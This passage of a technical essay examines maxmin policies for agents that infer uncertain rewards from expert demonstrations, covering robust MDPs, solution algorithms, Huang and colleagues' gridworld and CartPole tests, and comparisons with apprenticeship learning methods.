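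This can turn out badly in the cleaning robot's corridor. The expert cleaned cell 2 and stopped before the vase. With a tolerance of 0.1, the expert may have lost up to 0.1 by cleaning instead of switching off at once, so the weight of dust could be as low as −0.11. Copying the expert therefore earns −0.1 in the worst case, while switching off earns exactly 0, so the maxmin robot switches itself off without cleaning anything. With zero tolerance, cleaning and switching off tie.

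Excluding the all-zero reward would not be enough to fix this for a maxmin agent. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), which infers limits on behaviour from several experts, rules out rewards of this kind by assuming that at least two of the experts' policies earn different returns under each expert's reward. Even under this assumption, consistent rewards stay consistent when scaled down, so the adversary can shrink any possible benefit to almost nothing and leave possible harms at full size.

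The agent therefore needs something to set the scale. If the robot knows that dust is worth 0.5, cleaning cell 2 and stopping earns 0.45 under every remaining reward, and that becomes the maxmin policy. The designer then has to specify part of the reward by hand, and the value chosen affects whether the agent acts. When grass was worth −0.5 and the limit for water was −1, the better route had a worst case of −5. If the agent can also stay where it is and earn zero, it will set out only if the goal is worth more than 5. With the goal worth 10, as in Huang and colleagues' gridworld, an agent that would otherwise earn zero would cross up to nine cells of unknown terrain.

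A known penalty can also set the scale of the rewards if the demonstration links it to a benefit. Suppose each cell of grass has a reward of −0.1, and an expert who could have stayed put crosses four of them to reach a goal. With zero tolerance, the goal must be worth at least 0.4. An agent that must cross two cells of grass to reach a similar goal is then guaranteed a return of at least 0.2, so it goes. If it had to cross six, its worst-case return would be −0.2, so it would stay put.

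### What the guarantee depends on

If the true weights belong to P_R, the maxmin policy's true expected return is at least its worst-case value. If they lie outside P_R, the guarantee fails, and the agent cannot tell this from the calculation. In the third row of the water table, the agent crosses because P_R rules out water being worse than −1. If water is actually worth −3, crossing earns −9, which is below both the −5 the agent calculated and the −6 it would have earned by going round.

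The guarantee also depends on the features. A harm that no feature detects, as with the vase, cannot affect the worst case. Features that are too coarse can also make a demonstration misleading. Suppose one feature covers both puddles and rivers, and an expert walks through puddles to save a few steps. The agent concludes that water is fairly harmless and may then walk into a river. A separate feature for rivers would have kept their weight uncertain, and the agent would have applied the penalty for unfamiliar terrain.

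Finally, the agent needs accurate transition probabilities, because it uses them to compute the feature counts. Suppose grass is worth −0.1, so that the detour looks better, but the detour runs along the water's edge. At each of its twelve cells, the agent has a one-in-eight chance of slipping and crossing one extra cell of water. That adds 1.5 cells of water on average, which lowers the detour's worst case from −1.2 to −2.7, slightly worse than the direct route's −2.6. An agent whose model leaves out the slipping would choose the detour and wrongly calculate that it guarantees at least −1.2.

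### Uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

Robust MDPs, in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities instead of the reward, address that last problem. The objective has the same max–min form, but the problem is much harder. The return adds a reward weight once for each visit, so for a fixed policy it is linear in the weights, and a linear program can find the worst weights in a flat-sided set. Transition probabilities multiply across steps, so an agent that slips with probability p at each step gets through twelve steps without slipping with probability (1 − p)¹². Grand-Clément shows that for a general set of transition probabilities, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all such problems.

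Memory can also help when transitions are uncertain. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other leads to a state with no reward, after which the agent returns to choose again. The agent doesn't know which action is which, but it finds out after one try because it can see which state it reaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy with memory guarantees a return of about 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees about 2.37. An agent that sees only states and actions can't learn unknown reward weights this way.

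To make the problem manageable, researchers commonly assume that the set of transition probabilities splits into independent pieces, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. Under this assumption, called rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state, or for each combination of state and action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising cannot improve the worst case when the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, but can when the adversary chooses once per state. A coin toss helped in the mud and sand example because the two weights were linked, so the adversary could not make both terrains bad at once.

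Rectangularity also makes the worst case more pessimistic. In the earlier example of a route across two cells of mud and two of sand, the worst case is −2 if one pair of weights applies to the whole run. An adversary who could choose a new pair for each cell would penalize mud in the mud cells and sand in the sand cells, for a total of −4. Huang and colleagues apply a single reward to the whole environment. The planning in *Inverse Reward Design* instead takes the worst reward for each step or each trajectory, which they suggest may be too pessimistic.

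An agent unsure of both its rewards and its transitions cannot simply combine the two methods. Grand-Clément's method for the joint problem requires the rewards, like the transitions, to be rectangular, meaning that the reward in one state can vary independently of the reward in another. Rewards built from weights on shared features don't meet this requirement, because a single weight for water sets the reward in every cell that contains water. The agent needs that shared weight to apply what it learns from an expert about one stretch of water to the others.

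## How is the maxmin policy computed, and how does it behave in tests?

Finding the best policy for a fixed reward is an ordinary planning problem, and finding the worst consistent reward for a fixed policy is a linear program. Both are easy on their own. The maxmin problem is harder because the policy must do well under whichever consistent reward is worst for it.

A small game can be solved by making a table with the agent's pure strategies (those without randomising) as rows and the adversary's as columns, then using a linear program to find the best odds for mixing the rows. In this game the rows are the deterministic policies and the columns are the corners of P_R, since some corner always gives the lowest return. There are far too many of both to list. Huang and colleagues test their agent on a 50 × 50 grid, which with four moves per cell has 4^2500 deterministic policies, or about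 10^1505. With 25 features, the box of weights between −1 and 1 has 33 million corners before the expert's constraints cut it down.

They propose two methods that avoid the table. Both rely on an MDP solver, which here means any algorithm that takes a reward and returns the best policy for it, along with that policy's feature counts.

### The exact method

The exact method needs a separation oracle for each set it searches. Given a point, this routine either confirms that the point belongs to the set or returns a linear inequality that the point violates and every member of the set satisfies. Ram (2025), in *Cutting Plane Methods*, lists it alongside the optimisation oracle, which takes a direction and returns the member of the set furthest in that direction.

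The consistency test for reward weights is already a separation oracle for P_R. In the example where the expert crossed four cells of grass instead of one of grass and two of gravel, suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the test weights are g = −0.5 for grass and v = 0 for gravel. The solver finds that the gravel route earns −0.5 and the expert's route earns −2. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the tolerance, so the oracle rejects the weights and returns the violated constraint, 3g − 2v ≥ −0.5.

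The ellipsoid method, which Boyd describes in lecture slides for a Stanford course, can search a set using only such an oracle. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the set, and queries the centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, the inequality it returns rules out at least half of the ellipsoid. The method then draws the smallest ellipsoid that covers what remains and queries its centre. In n dimensions, each step multiplies the volume by less than e^(−1/2n). Eventually either the oracle accepts a centre or the ellipsoid becomes too small to contain the set, in which case the set is empty. To find the best point in the set, the method can discard everything that scores worse than the best centre accepted so far.

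Huang and colleagues apply this to a linear program with k + 1 unknowns, the k feature counts and a guaranteed return z:

$$\max\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu\in P_F,\qquad z\le \mu\cdot w\ \text{ for every } w\in P_R$$

One of the two things a separation oracle for this program must check about a proposed pair (μ, z) is whether any consistent reward gives μ a return below z. The ellipsoid method uses the oracle for P_R to find the worst reward w* for μ. If μ · w* is less than z, the separation oracle returns the inequality z ≤ μ · w*.

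The method must first check whether any policy can achieve μ. This is harder because it requires a separation oracle for P_F, and the MDP solver is an optimisation oracle. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981) showed that either kind of oracle can be used to build the other in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The check looks for reward weights that would give μ a higher reward than any real policy. If such weights exist, no policy can achieve μ.

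Suppose someone proposes a dust count of 1.71 and a vase count of 0.4 for the cleaning robot's corridor, which would mean cleaning all the dust while hitting the vase half as often as the robot that goes to the end. With weights of 1 for dust and 0 for the vase, the solver returns the policy of going to the end. It earns 1.71, the same as the proposal, so these weights don't rule the proposal out. But the result narrows the search, because the proposal can only beat going to the end if the vase weight is negative. With weights of 1 and −1, the proposal earns 1.31 and the best real policy earns 0.9, so the oracle rejects the proposal and returns the inequality that the dust count minus the vase count is at most 0.9.

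A proposal of 1 and 0.3 passes every such test. The search ends when no weights remain that could rule it out. By then, the solver has returned a set of policies whose feature counts surround the proposal, so some mixture of them matches it exactly. Here, the robot should stop after cell 2 with probability 0.41, go to the end with probability 0.37, and switch off at once with probability 0.22. A small linear program finds these probabilities, and the same step turns the best μ into a policy that an agent can follow.

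Huang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, given an exact polynomial-time solver and a separation oracle for P_R, the method finds the exact maxmin policy in polynomial time. The method treats the solver as a black box, so it does not need the transition probabilities.

Polynomial time can still be very slow. Sagnol (2019), in *Convex Optimization*, shows that the number of queries grows with n² log(R/r), where R is the radius of the starting ball and r is the radius of the smallest set one needs to detect. With 25 features, narrowing the search a thousandfold in every direction could take about 9,300 steps of the outer search. At each step, testing whether μ is achievable could take about 8,600 calls to the MDP solver, or about 80 million calls in total. A reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues asked for such a count for both methods. The published version gives running times only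 for the second method, which Huang and colleagues recommend for practical use.

### Follow the perturbed leader

In the second method, the agent and the adversary play the game repeatedly, each responding to the other's past moves. In the mud and sand example, the agent switches to sand after encountering bad mud, the adversary responds by making sand bad, and the agent switches back. Both players keep switching, but over many rounds the agent crosses mud about half the time, and that average is the maxmin policy.

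Following the leader, which means always choosing the option with the lowest total cost so far, can go badly wrong. *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives an example with two options. In the first period, the first option costs 0 and the second costs 0.5. In the second period, the first costs 1 and the second costs 0, and these two costs then swap every period. The option with the lower total is always the one about to cost 1, so following the leader incurs a cost of 1 in every period after the first. Sticking to either option would have cost about half as much.

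Kalai and Vempala's remedy is to add random numbers to the totals before choosing, much like a method Hannan devised in the 1950s. This makes the choice harder to exploit, but too much noise makes it slow to respond when one option really is better. They prove that after T periods the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by an amount proportional to √T. The average excess per period, a form of regret measured against the best single choice in hindsight, therefore shrinks towards zero.

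Huang and colleagues let both players follow this rule. They begin with an arbitrary policy and arbitrary weights, and in round t:

1. The agent adds up all the adversary's past weights, adds a random number between 0 and k√T to each total, and asks the MDP solver for the best policy under the result.
2. The adversary adds up the feature counts of all the agent's past policies, adds random numbers from the same range, and finds the consistent weights that make the resulting total return as low as possible.

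After T rounds, the method outputs a random mixture, which picks one of the T policies with equal probability and follows it for the whole run.

The method suits this problem because neither step requires listing the strategies. Multiplicative weights, another well-known method, keeps a score for every pure strategy and updates every score in each round, which is infeasible with 10^1505 policies. Syed and Schapire could use multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning because their adversary has only one pure strategy per feature.

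A round takes more computation than a single call to the solver, since the adversary's step has to search P_R and each consistency test calls the solver again. Those calls are for the expert's environment, which may be much smaller than the agent's. P_R stays the same throughout, so a program can keep every inequality it finds and reuse it in later rounds. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues replace the ellipsoid method in this step with the analytic-centre cutting-plane method, which also narrows a region by adding inequalities but chooses its query points differently. Boyd, in *ConvexOptimizationII-Lecture07*, recommends that method for problems where only an oracle of this kind is available.

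### What the error bound is worth

Theorem 2 says how close the mixture comes to the true maxmin policy. Write V for the maxmin value, and pick any ξ between 0 and 1/2. The chance is then at least 1 − 2ξ that no consistent reward gives the mixture a return lower than

$$V-\Big(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\Big)\frac{k^2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The proof gives each player a regret of at most B = k²√T(3 + 2√ln(1/ξ)) and then chains three inequalities. Write μ_t and w_t for the choices in round t:

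$$\min_{w\in P_R}\sum_t \mu_t\cdot w\ \ge\ \sum_t\mu_t\cdot w_t-B\ \ge\ \max_{\mu\in P_F}\sum_t\mu\cdot w_t-2B\ \ge\ TV-2B$$

The first step holds because the adversary did nearly as well as the best single reward in hindsight. The second holds because the agent did nearly as well as the best single policy. The last holds because the average of the adversary's weights is a consistent reward, and under any consistent reward some policy earns at least V. Dividing by T gives the theorem.

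With five features and ξ = 0.05, which gives 90% confidence, the error bound after 5,000 rounds is about 4.6. That is large for a gridworld where the goal adds 10 to the reward and each cell of the worst familiar terrain subtracts 0.5. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10 million rounds.

The constants are also too small for feature counts as Huang and colleagues define them. Their proof assumes that the k feature counts add up to at most k, which is guaranteed if each count is at most 1. But a discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at the discount factor of 0.95 used in their gridworld. Recalculating with counts of up to 20 for each feature and the same random numbers raises the bound after 5,000 rounds from 4.6 to about 54. The bound is lower for terrain features because each cell has only one terrain type,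 so the counts add up to at most 20 in total. Leaving the goal aside, the bound is then about 6.9, and reaching 0.1 takes about 24 million rounds. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the argument holds, but with a weaker guarantee.

This kind of bound covers the worst possible game, so actual runs may converge much faster. We can measure the error of a particular run directly by computing two returns. The first is the mixture's return under the worst consistent reward, which the agent is sure to get. The second is the best policy's return under the average of the adversary's weights, which no policy can guarantee to exceed. The maxmin value lies between the two returns, so the run can stop when they are close. Huang and colleagues report that one set of runs appeared to converge after 325 rounds, but they do not say how they judged this or report the gap between the two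 returns.

### When the solver is only approximate

Exact solvers are practical for small grids but not for most tasks with continuous states. An approximate solver may find a policy whose return is up to η below the best. This error does little harm in the agent's step, because *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (2014) proves that following an approximate leader adds little to the regret as long as η is small. Huang and colleagues build on that result.

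An approximate solver causes more trouble for the consistency test. The solver may miss a policy that beats the expert by more than ε, so the test accepts weights it should reject. The test can even accept two sets of weights and reject their average, because the solver happened to find a better policy for the averaged weights. Huang and colleagues call such a test a weird separation oracle, since the weights it accepts need not form a convex set.

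They repair it using two facts. First, the test never rejects a consistent reward, because any policy the solver has found actually earns the value the test assigns to it. Second, any weights the test accepts are consistent at the slightly larger tolerance of ε + η. Scaling them by ε/(ε + η), as before, makes them consistent at ε. The resulting guarantee matches Theorem 2 except for an extra error of 4c, and the designer can make c as small as desired.

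The repair requires a very accurate solver. With five features, 5,000 rounds and a tolerance ε of 0.5, the consistency test needs a solver accurate to about 0.00000005 to keep the extra error within 0.1. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms (2017)* similarly notes that when Kalai and Vempala's method is used with an approximate solver, the required accuracy tightens as the number of rounds grows, which can make running times prohibitive. The tolerance must also be positive, because if ε is zero, the scaling factor is zero and so are all the weights.

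### A single linear program for small problems

Neither method is necessary when the states and transition probabilities are known and there are not too many states. We can then turn the adversary's minimisation into a maximisation and combine it with the agent's to get a single maximisation problem.

The worst case for a policy is the strongest lower limit on its return that we can deduce from the expert's behaviour. For example, with the expert who preferred grass to gravel and a tolerance of zero, the route across six cells of grass and two of water has a worst case of exactly −6. The demonstration shows that 3g ≥ 2v, so six cells of grass are worth at least as much as four of gravel. Since no terrain can be worse than −1, four cells of gravel are worth at least −4 and two of water at least −2, which gives a total of at least −6 for the route.

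The general version works in the same way. Let μ′ be the feature counts of any policy in the expert's environment. Every consistent w satisfies (μ_E − μ′) · w ≥ −ε. Use this inequality λ times, where λ can be any non-negative number, and write the agent's feature counts as

$$\mu=\lambda(\mu_E-\mu')+\alpha-\beta,\qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0$$

α and β hold whatever the expert's choice does not account for. Each unit of that remainder can lower μ · w by at most 1, so μ · w is at least −ελ minus the sum of the entries of α and β. In the example, λ = 2 accounts for the six cells of grass and leaves four of gravel and two of water. With a tolerance of 0.5, using the inequality twice lowers the worst case by another 1, from −6 to −7.

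By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best limit of this form equals the worst case exactly. The agent can therefore choose its policy and the deduction together. Let x be the agent's occupancy measure in its own environment, and let y be λ times the occupancy measure of the alternative policy in the expert's environment, whose probabilities carry the label E:

$$\max_{x,\,y,\,\lambda,\,\alpha,\,\beta\ \ge\ 0}\ -\varepsilon\lambda-\sum_j(\alpha_j+\beta_j)$$

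$$\sum_s\phi(s)\sum_a x_{sa}=\lambda\mu_E-\sum_s\phi(s)\sum_a y_{sa}+\alpha-\beta$$

$$\sum_a x_{sa}=\Pr(s_0=s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x_{s'a'}P(s\mid s',a')$$

$$\sum_a y_{sa}=\lambda\Pr{}_{\!E}(s_0=s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}y_{s'a'}P_E(s\mid s',a')$$

If the designer already knows a weight, such as 10 for the goal, that feature's term in the objective becomes 10(α_j − β_j). The solution also gives a policy directly. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability x_sa divided by the sum of the entries for s. It randomises at each step and does not have to store thousands of policies.

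For a 10 × 10 demonstration, a 50 × 50 test map, four moves and five features, the program has about 10,400 unknowns and 2,600 equations. That is a modest size for linear programming software, but other methods may be faster. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) studied a robot that must cross a building without knowing where an opponent has put sensors. They wrote the problem as one linear program, with a finite list of possible cost functions in place of P_R, and compared it with a method they call the double oracle.

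The double oracle starts with one policy and one cost function. It solves the game restricted to these, finds each player's best response to the solution from among all the strategies, adds these responses to the game, and solves it again. It stops when neither player has a new response to add, or when the upper and lower bounds on the game's value are close enough. On a 54 × 45 grid with 32 possible sensor placements, the linear program took 56.8 seconds and the double oracle took 1.9 seconds. On a 135 × 113 grid with 92 placements, the times were 8,713 seconds and 18.3 seconds, although a shortage of memory partly slowed the linear program.

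The double oracle needs the same two routines as Huang and colleagues' second method, a planner and a search for the worst reward. It finished in 14 to 47 rounds in these tests. It could in principle take a very long time on a set with as many corners as P_R, and it has no guarantee like Theorem 2. Huang and colleagues do not test it, though it would have been a natural comparison for follow the perturbed leader.

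### Crossing unfamiliar terrain

Huang and colleagues mainly test the maxmin policy in a gridworld, where an agent crosses a map one cell at a time to reach a goal worth 10. The expert's 10 × 10 map has four types of terrain in equal shares. The agent's 50 × 50 map adds a fifth type, again with equal shares. In the reported results, the four familiar terrains have weights of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, and the expert follows the best policy for those weights. The agent sees only the expert's behaviour, with a tolerance of 0.5.

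They run follow the perturbed leader for 5,000 rounds and average only the last 2,500 policies, whereas Theorem 2 averages all of them. They do not explain the change, but the random numbers may be the reason. These are never negative, and with five features and 5,000 rounds they can be as large as 354. In the early rounds they can outweigh everything the agent has learned and make all terrain look rewarding, so the agent would rather wander than reach the goal.

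The test compares the maxmin agent with a baseline agent that knows the true weights of the four familiar terrains and draws the fifth terrain's weight at random between −1 and 0. Over 100 runs with the same expert, the maxmin agent never entered the fifth terrain and divided its time among the other four in roughly the same proportions as the expert. The baseline agent often crossed the fifth. In an earlier workshop version, Huang and colleagues also show a maxmin policy that produces two different paths to the goal, which they attribute to the adversarial choice of rewards. A policy that randomises would be expected to vary its path in this way.

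The baseline is weak because in half of all draws its weight for the fifth terrain is better than −0.5, the weight of the worst familiar terrain, and in a tenth of them the fifth terrain appears to be the best on the map. A fairer baseline would set the unknown weight to −1, as the maxmin agent in effect does. It might avoid the fifth terrain just as reliably without solving a game. The maxmin method adds a way to handle the familiar terrains, whose weights it has to infer from the expert, but the test does not measure how much worse it performs than it would if it knew those weights.

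The maps also make it fairly easy to avoid unfamiliar terrain, since four cells in five are familiar and there is usually a way round the rest. Huang and colleagues kept only maps where, for every consistent reward, their planner could find a way for the agent to reach the goal. This filter matters because opposite corners of the map are 98 moves apart, and at a discount factor of 0.95, a goal reward of 10 shrinks to about 0.07 over that distance. Under some rewards, moving back and forth between two cells of good terrain could give a higher return than heading for the goal.

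In a second version of the test, the agent moves in a random direction one time in ten, whatever action it chooses. The maxmin agent then keeps further from the fifth terrain and avoids its edges. It still enters that terrain occasionally, but much less often than the baseline does.

On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, follow the perturbed leader appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took an average of 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, or about ten seconds per round. The bound in Theorem 2 is about 450 for these settings, but terrain rewards could never add up to more than 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing about these runs. Another reviewer of the Huang and colleagues paper doubted that calling the solver repeatedly would scale to larger problems. The concern is reasonable, since every round solves a new planning problem. If training a single policy took a day, 325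 rounds would take most of a year. Policy-gradient methods avoid starting again in each round by improving one policy a little at a time.

The same reviewer asked for an experimental comparison with Syed and Schapire's method. Huang and colleagues reply in the published paper that apprenticeship learning requires the expert and the agent to share an environment, so someone would have to assign a reward to the fifth terrain. That explains why they did not compare the methods on the 50 × 50 map, but they could have done so on the expert's own map, where both apply.

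### Balancing a pole near unknown blocks

The other test uses CartPole, a standard control task where a cart moves left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it survives. Huang and colleagues add two blocks to the track, a blue one just left of the centre and a yellow one further to the right, with a gap between them. The agent doesn't know what reward either block gives.

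The agent learns about the blocks from two experts, each trained with only one block present. For Expert A, the blue block subtracts 2 from the reward per step, and the expert tends to stay to the right of it. For Expert B, the yellow block adds 2 per step, and the expert also moves to the right. Expert B averages a reward of more than 1,000 per episode. In an episode of 500 steps, that would mean spending more than half the time on the yellow block.

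| Demonstrations | Behaviour of the maxmin agent with both blocks present |
|---|---|
| Expert A | Stays in a narrow range slightly right of the centre, avoiding both blocks |
| Experts A and B | Uses a wider range that extends further right, over the yellow block |

These results come from 2,000 test episodes. Huang and colleagues interpret the first row as showing that the agent learns from Expert A to avoid the blue block, but an agent with no demonstrations would also have reason to avoid it, because it would have to assume the worst about both blocks. Seeing an expert avoid the blue block limits how good the block can be, but when a maxmin agent can easily stay off the block, its choice depends only on how bad the block might be.

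Expert B's demonstration stops the agent from avoiding the yellow block but gives it no reason to seek the block out. An expert who spent so long on the block would be far from optimal if it were harmful, so the demonstration rules out rewards that are more than slightly negative. It doesn't show that the block is good, because the expert would lose nothing by standing there if the reward were zero. The agent therefore misses most of the reward that Expert B earned there.

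CartPole has continuous states, so the solver here is Q-learning, which estimates from experience how much return each action leads to. Q-learning isn't guaranteed to find a policy within a given distance of the best, so the theorems about approximate solvers don't cover this test. A weak solver makes the consistency test more cautious, because it fails to find policies that beat the expert, and the test then keeps rewards that it should discard. In the agent's own step, a weak solver produces worse policies. Huang and colleagues don't state their tolerance for CartPole, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

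The designers supplied both blocks as features, each defined by an exact range of positions on the track, so the agent started with the two stretches where the reward was uncertain already marked. A camera image of the track would not have provided this information. Huang and colleagues leave rewards that are not linear in known features as an open problem.

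## When should the agent copy the expert, and when should it depart?

The maxmin agent uses the expert's behaviour only to narrow down the possible rewards, so it may act quite differently from the expert. This can protect it from the expert's mistakes, but can also make it ignore something the expert knew. To judge whether departing from the expert is worthwhile, we need to know how well copying works and what to compare the agent's return with.

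### How copying errors compound

Behavioural cloning is the most literal way to copy. Suppose a clone picks a wrong action with probability q at each step while it is in states the expert would visit. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake, and it loses 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most qt, so its expected loss over T steps is at most

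$$q(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{qT(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this limit is about 5 for a run of 100 steps and about 20 for a run of 200. A clone that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only 0.1 and 0.2. With discounting, the limit is q/(1 − γ)² for a clone that never recovers and q/(1 − γ) for one that always does, so the first is 20 times the second at a discount factor of 0.95. How close a real clone comes to the worst case depends on the task; for example, a small steering error matters much less on a wide empty road than beside a cliff.

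*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) sorts imitation methods into offline, online and interactive ones. Cloning is offline because it learns only from recordings. An online method can also run its own policy in the environment or a simulator, and an interactive one, such as DAgger, can get more guidance from the expert. Both can correct the drift because they account for where the learner's own actions lead.

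### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning is an online method. It copies the expert's feature counts instead of the expert's actions:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

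In the cleaning robot's three-cell corridor, the expert stops after cell 2, with a dust count of 0.9 and a vase count of 0. Suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of going to the end, whose counts are 1.71 and 0.81. The expert's counts are both lower, so the algorithm's first guess at the reward penalises dust and vases equally. The best policy for that guess is to switch off at once, which gives counts of zero. The algorithm then looks for weights that make the expert score higher than both policies by the widest margin, and finds a ratio of 0.16 for dust to −0.35 for the vase. With those weights, the best policy is to stop after cell 2, which matches the expert exactly.

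The final weights make sense here, but the method does not require them to. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the algorithm as a contest between a classifier trained to tell the expert from the imitator and an imitator trained to pass as the expert. On this reading, the "reward" is whatever currently distinguishes the expert from the imitator.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies has feature counts within a small distance d of the expert's. If the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, then

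$$|w\cdot\mu-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu-\mu_E\rVert\ \le\ d$$

where the double bars denote ordinary straight-line length. The guarantee applies to the return over the whole run, so errors don't compound in the way they do for a clone. It requires a good estimate of the expert's feature counts, however. With five features and a discount factor of 0.95, Abbeel and Ng's bound asks for about 85,000 demonstrations to come within 0.5 of the expert's return with 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure. In their gridworld tests a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance.

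The inequality limits how much better or worse than the expert the agent can do, so an agent that matches feature counts is only as safe as the expert. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced all of them, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 for that demonstration and 0.133 for the copy.

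### Trying to beat the expert

Syed and Schapire wanted an apprentice that could do better than a poor expert and never worse. They assume the designer knows the direction in which each feature counts, even if not by how much. After reversing the harmful features, so that more of every feature is good, they solve

$$v^*=\max_{\mu\in P_F}\ \min_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\ w\cdot(\mu-\mu_E)$$

The adversary now picks the weights that make the agent do worst relative to the expert. The value of this game, v*, is never negative, because the agent can always match the expert and score zero. If some policy has more of every feature than the expert, v* is positive, and the agent is certain to do better than the expert whatever the weights are.

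In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the features rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced those figures exactly, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. For another expert, who drove fast and ignored other cars, Syed and Schapire's algorithm matched the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

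The improvement over the expert comes from the designer's knowledge of whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. Syed and Schapire point out that a designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is zero and the algorithm mimics the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's does. If the designer is confident but wrong about a feature's direction, the algorithm will correct a good expert's restraint as if it were a mistake.

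Comparing the agent with a careless expert can also make the agent careless. Suppose the corridor's expert tosses a coin to decide whether to switch off at once or go to the end, so the vase breaks in half of all runs. The expert's dust count is 0.855 and its vase count is 0.405. Always stopping after cell 2 is better on both features, but by only 0.045 on dust. Going to the end in 22% of runs maximizes the worst-case margin, raising it from 0.045 to 0.225. The robot then collects more dust and still does better than the expert on vases, because the expert breaks them more often.

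Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, solve the same game in one step. They maximise a number B, subject to the agent's count of every feature exceeding the expert's by at least B, with the occupancy measure as the unknown. The result is a single stationary policy in place of a random mixture. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's return, while the quickest version of the 2007 algorithm took 1,402 seconds. (A hybrid that called a linear-programming solver in every round took 1,128.)

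The faster method did worse when the expert was poor. Syed and colleagues tested three driving experts, each excellent on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and averaged the returns over 10,000 random sets of weights:

| Expert | Expert's return | Linear program | 2007 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

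Both methods have the same guarantee, and Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to ties. The fast expert already has the highest possible speed score, so no policy can have a positive margin on speed, and v* is zero. Every policy that is equally fast and no worse in other respects solves the game, and the linear program may return any of them. A designer could break the ties by solving a second linear program that picks the tied policy with the largest total margin.

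### Two routes and three yardsticks

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how their aim differs from that of apprenticeship learning. Of two routes, the expert takes the top one, which earns 100 under the first candidate reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. Under the second reward, the expert falls 20 short of the best route. This is within the tolerance ε, set to 25, so both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, as is any weighted average of them.

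We can judge a policy by its return, by its margin over the expert, or by its regret against the best policy for each reward. Each yardstick favours a different policy:

| Policy | First reward | Second reward | Worst return | Worst margin over the expert | Largest regret against the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
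| Top with probability 1/3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | −6.7 | 6.7 |

The maxmin policy takes the bottom route, because its worst case is 90 and the top route's is 70. An apprentice that must do as well as the expert takes the top route, since the bottom would lose 10 under the first reward. The minimax regret policy mixes the two routes to make its largest regret as small as possible. If the agent takes the top route with probability p, its regret is 10(1 − p) under the first reward and 20p under the second. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/3.

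Huang and colleagues describe the bottom route as the more robust choice, which is true if robustness is judged by the lowest return. But a route's lowest return can change for reasons unrelated to the choice between routes. Suppose both routes end at the same place and the second reward adds 30 for arriving. The top route now earns 100 under both rewards, while the bottom earns 90 or 120, so the maxmin agent switches to the top, although neither route has improved relative to the other under either reward. The margin and the regret do not change, because both subtract one policy's return from another's and the extra 30 cancels out.

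The choice also depends on the tolerance ε. At ε = 0, a consistent reward must make the top route at least as good as the bottom. If a weighted average gives the first reward weight λ, the top route is worth 70 + 30λ, so λ must be at least 2/3. The top route then earns between 90 and 100, and both routes have a worst case of 90. A maxmin algorithm could return either, although the top route is at least as good under every remaining reward. Copying the expert is a sensible way to break such ties.

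### How much departing can gain

The tie is an instance of a general limit, which Huang and colleagues do not state but which follows from their definition of the consistent reward set. Let w′ be the consistent reward under which the expert's return is lowest. For any policy in the expert's own environment, with feature counts μ,

$$\min_{w\in P_R} w\cdot\mu\ \le\ w'\cdot\mu\ \le\ w'\cdot\mu_E+\varepsilon\ =\ \min_{w\in P_R} w\cdot\mu_E+\varepsilon$$

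The first step holds because a policy's worst case is no better than its return under w′. The second holds because no policy beats the expert by more than ε under a consistent reward. So in the expert's own environment, the maxmin policy improves on the expert's worst case by at most ε. If ε is zero, the expert's policy is already a maxmin policy, and the agent can copy it without solving the game.

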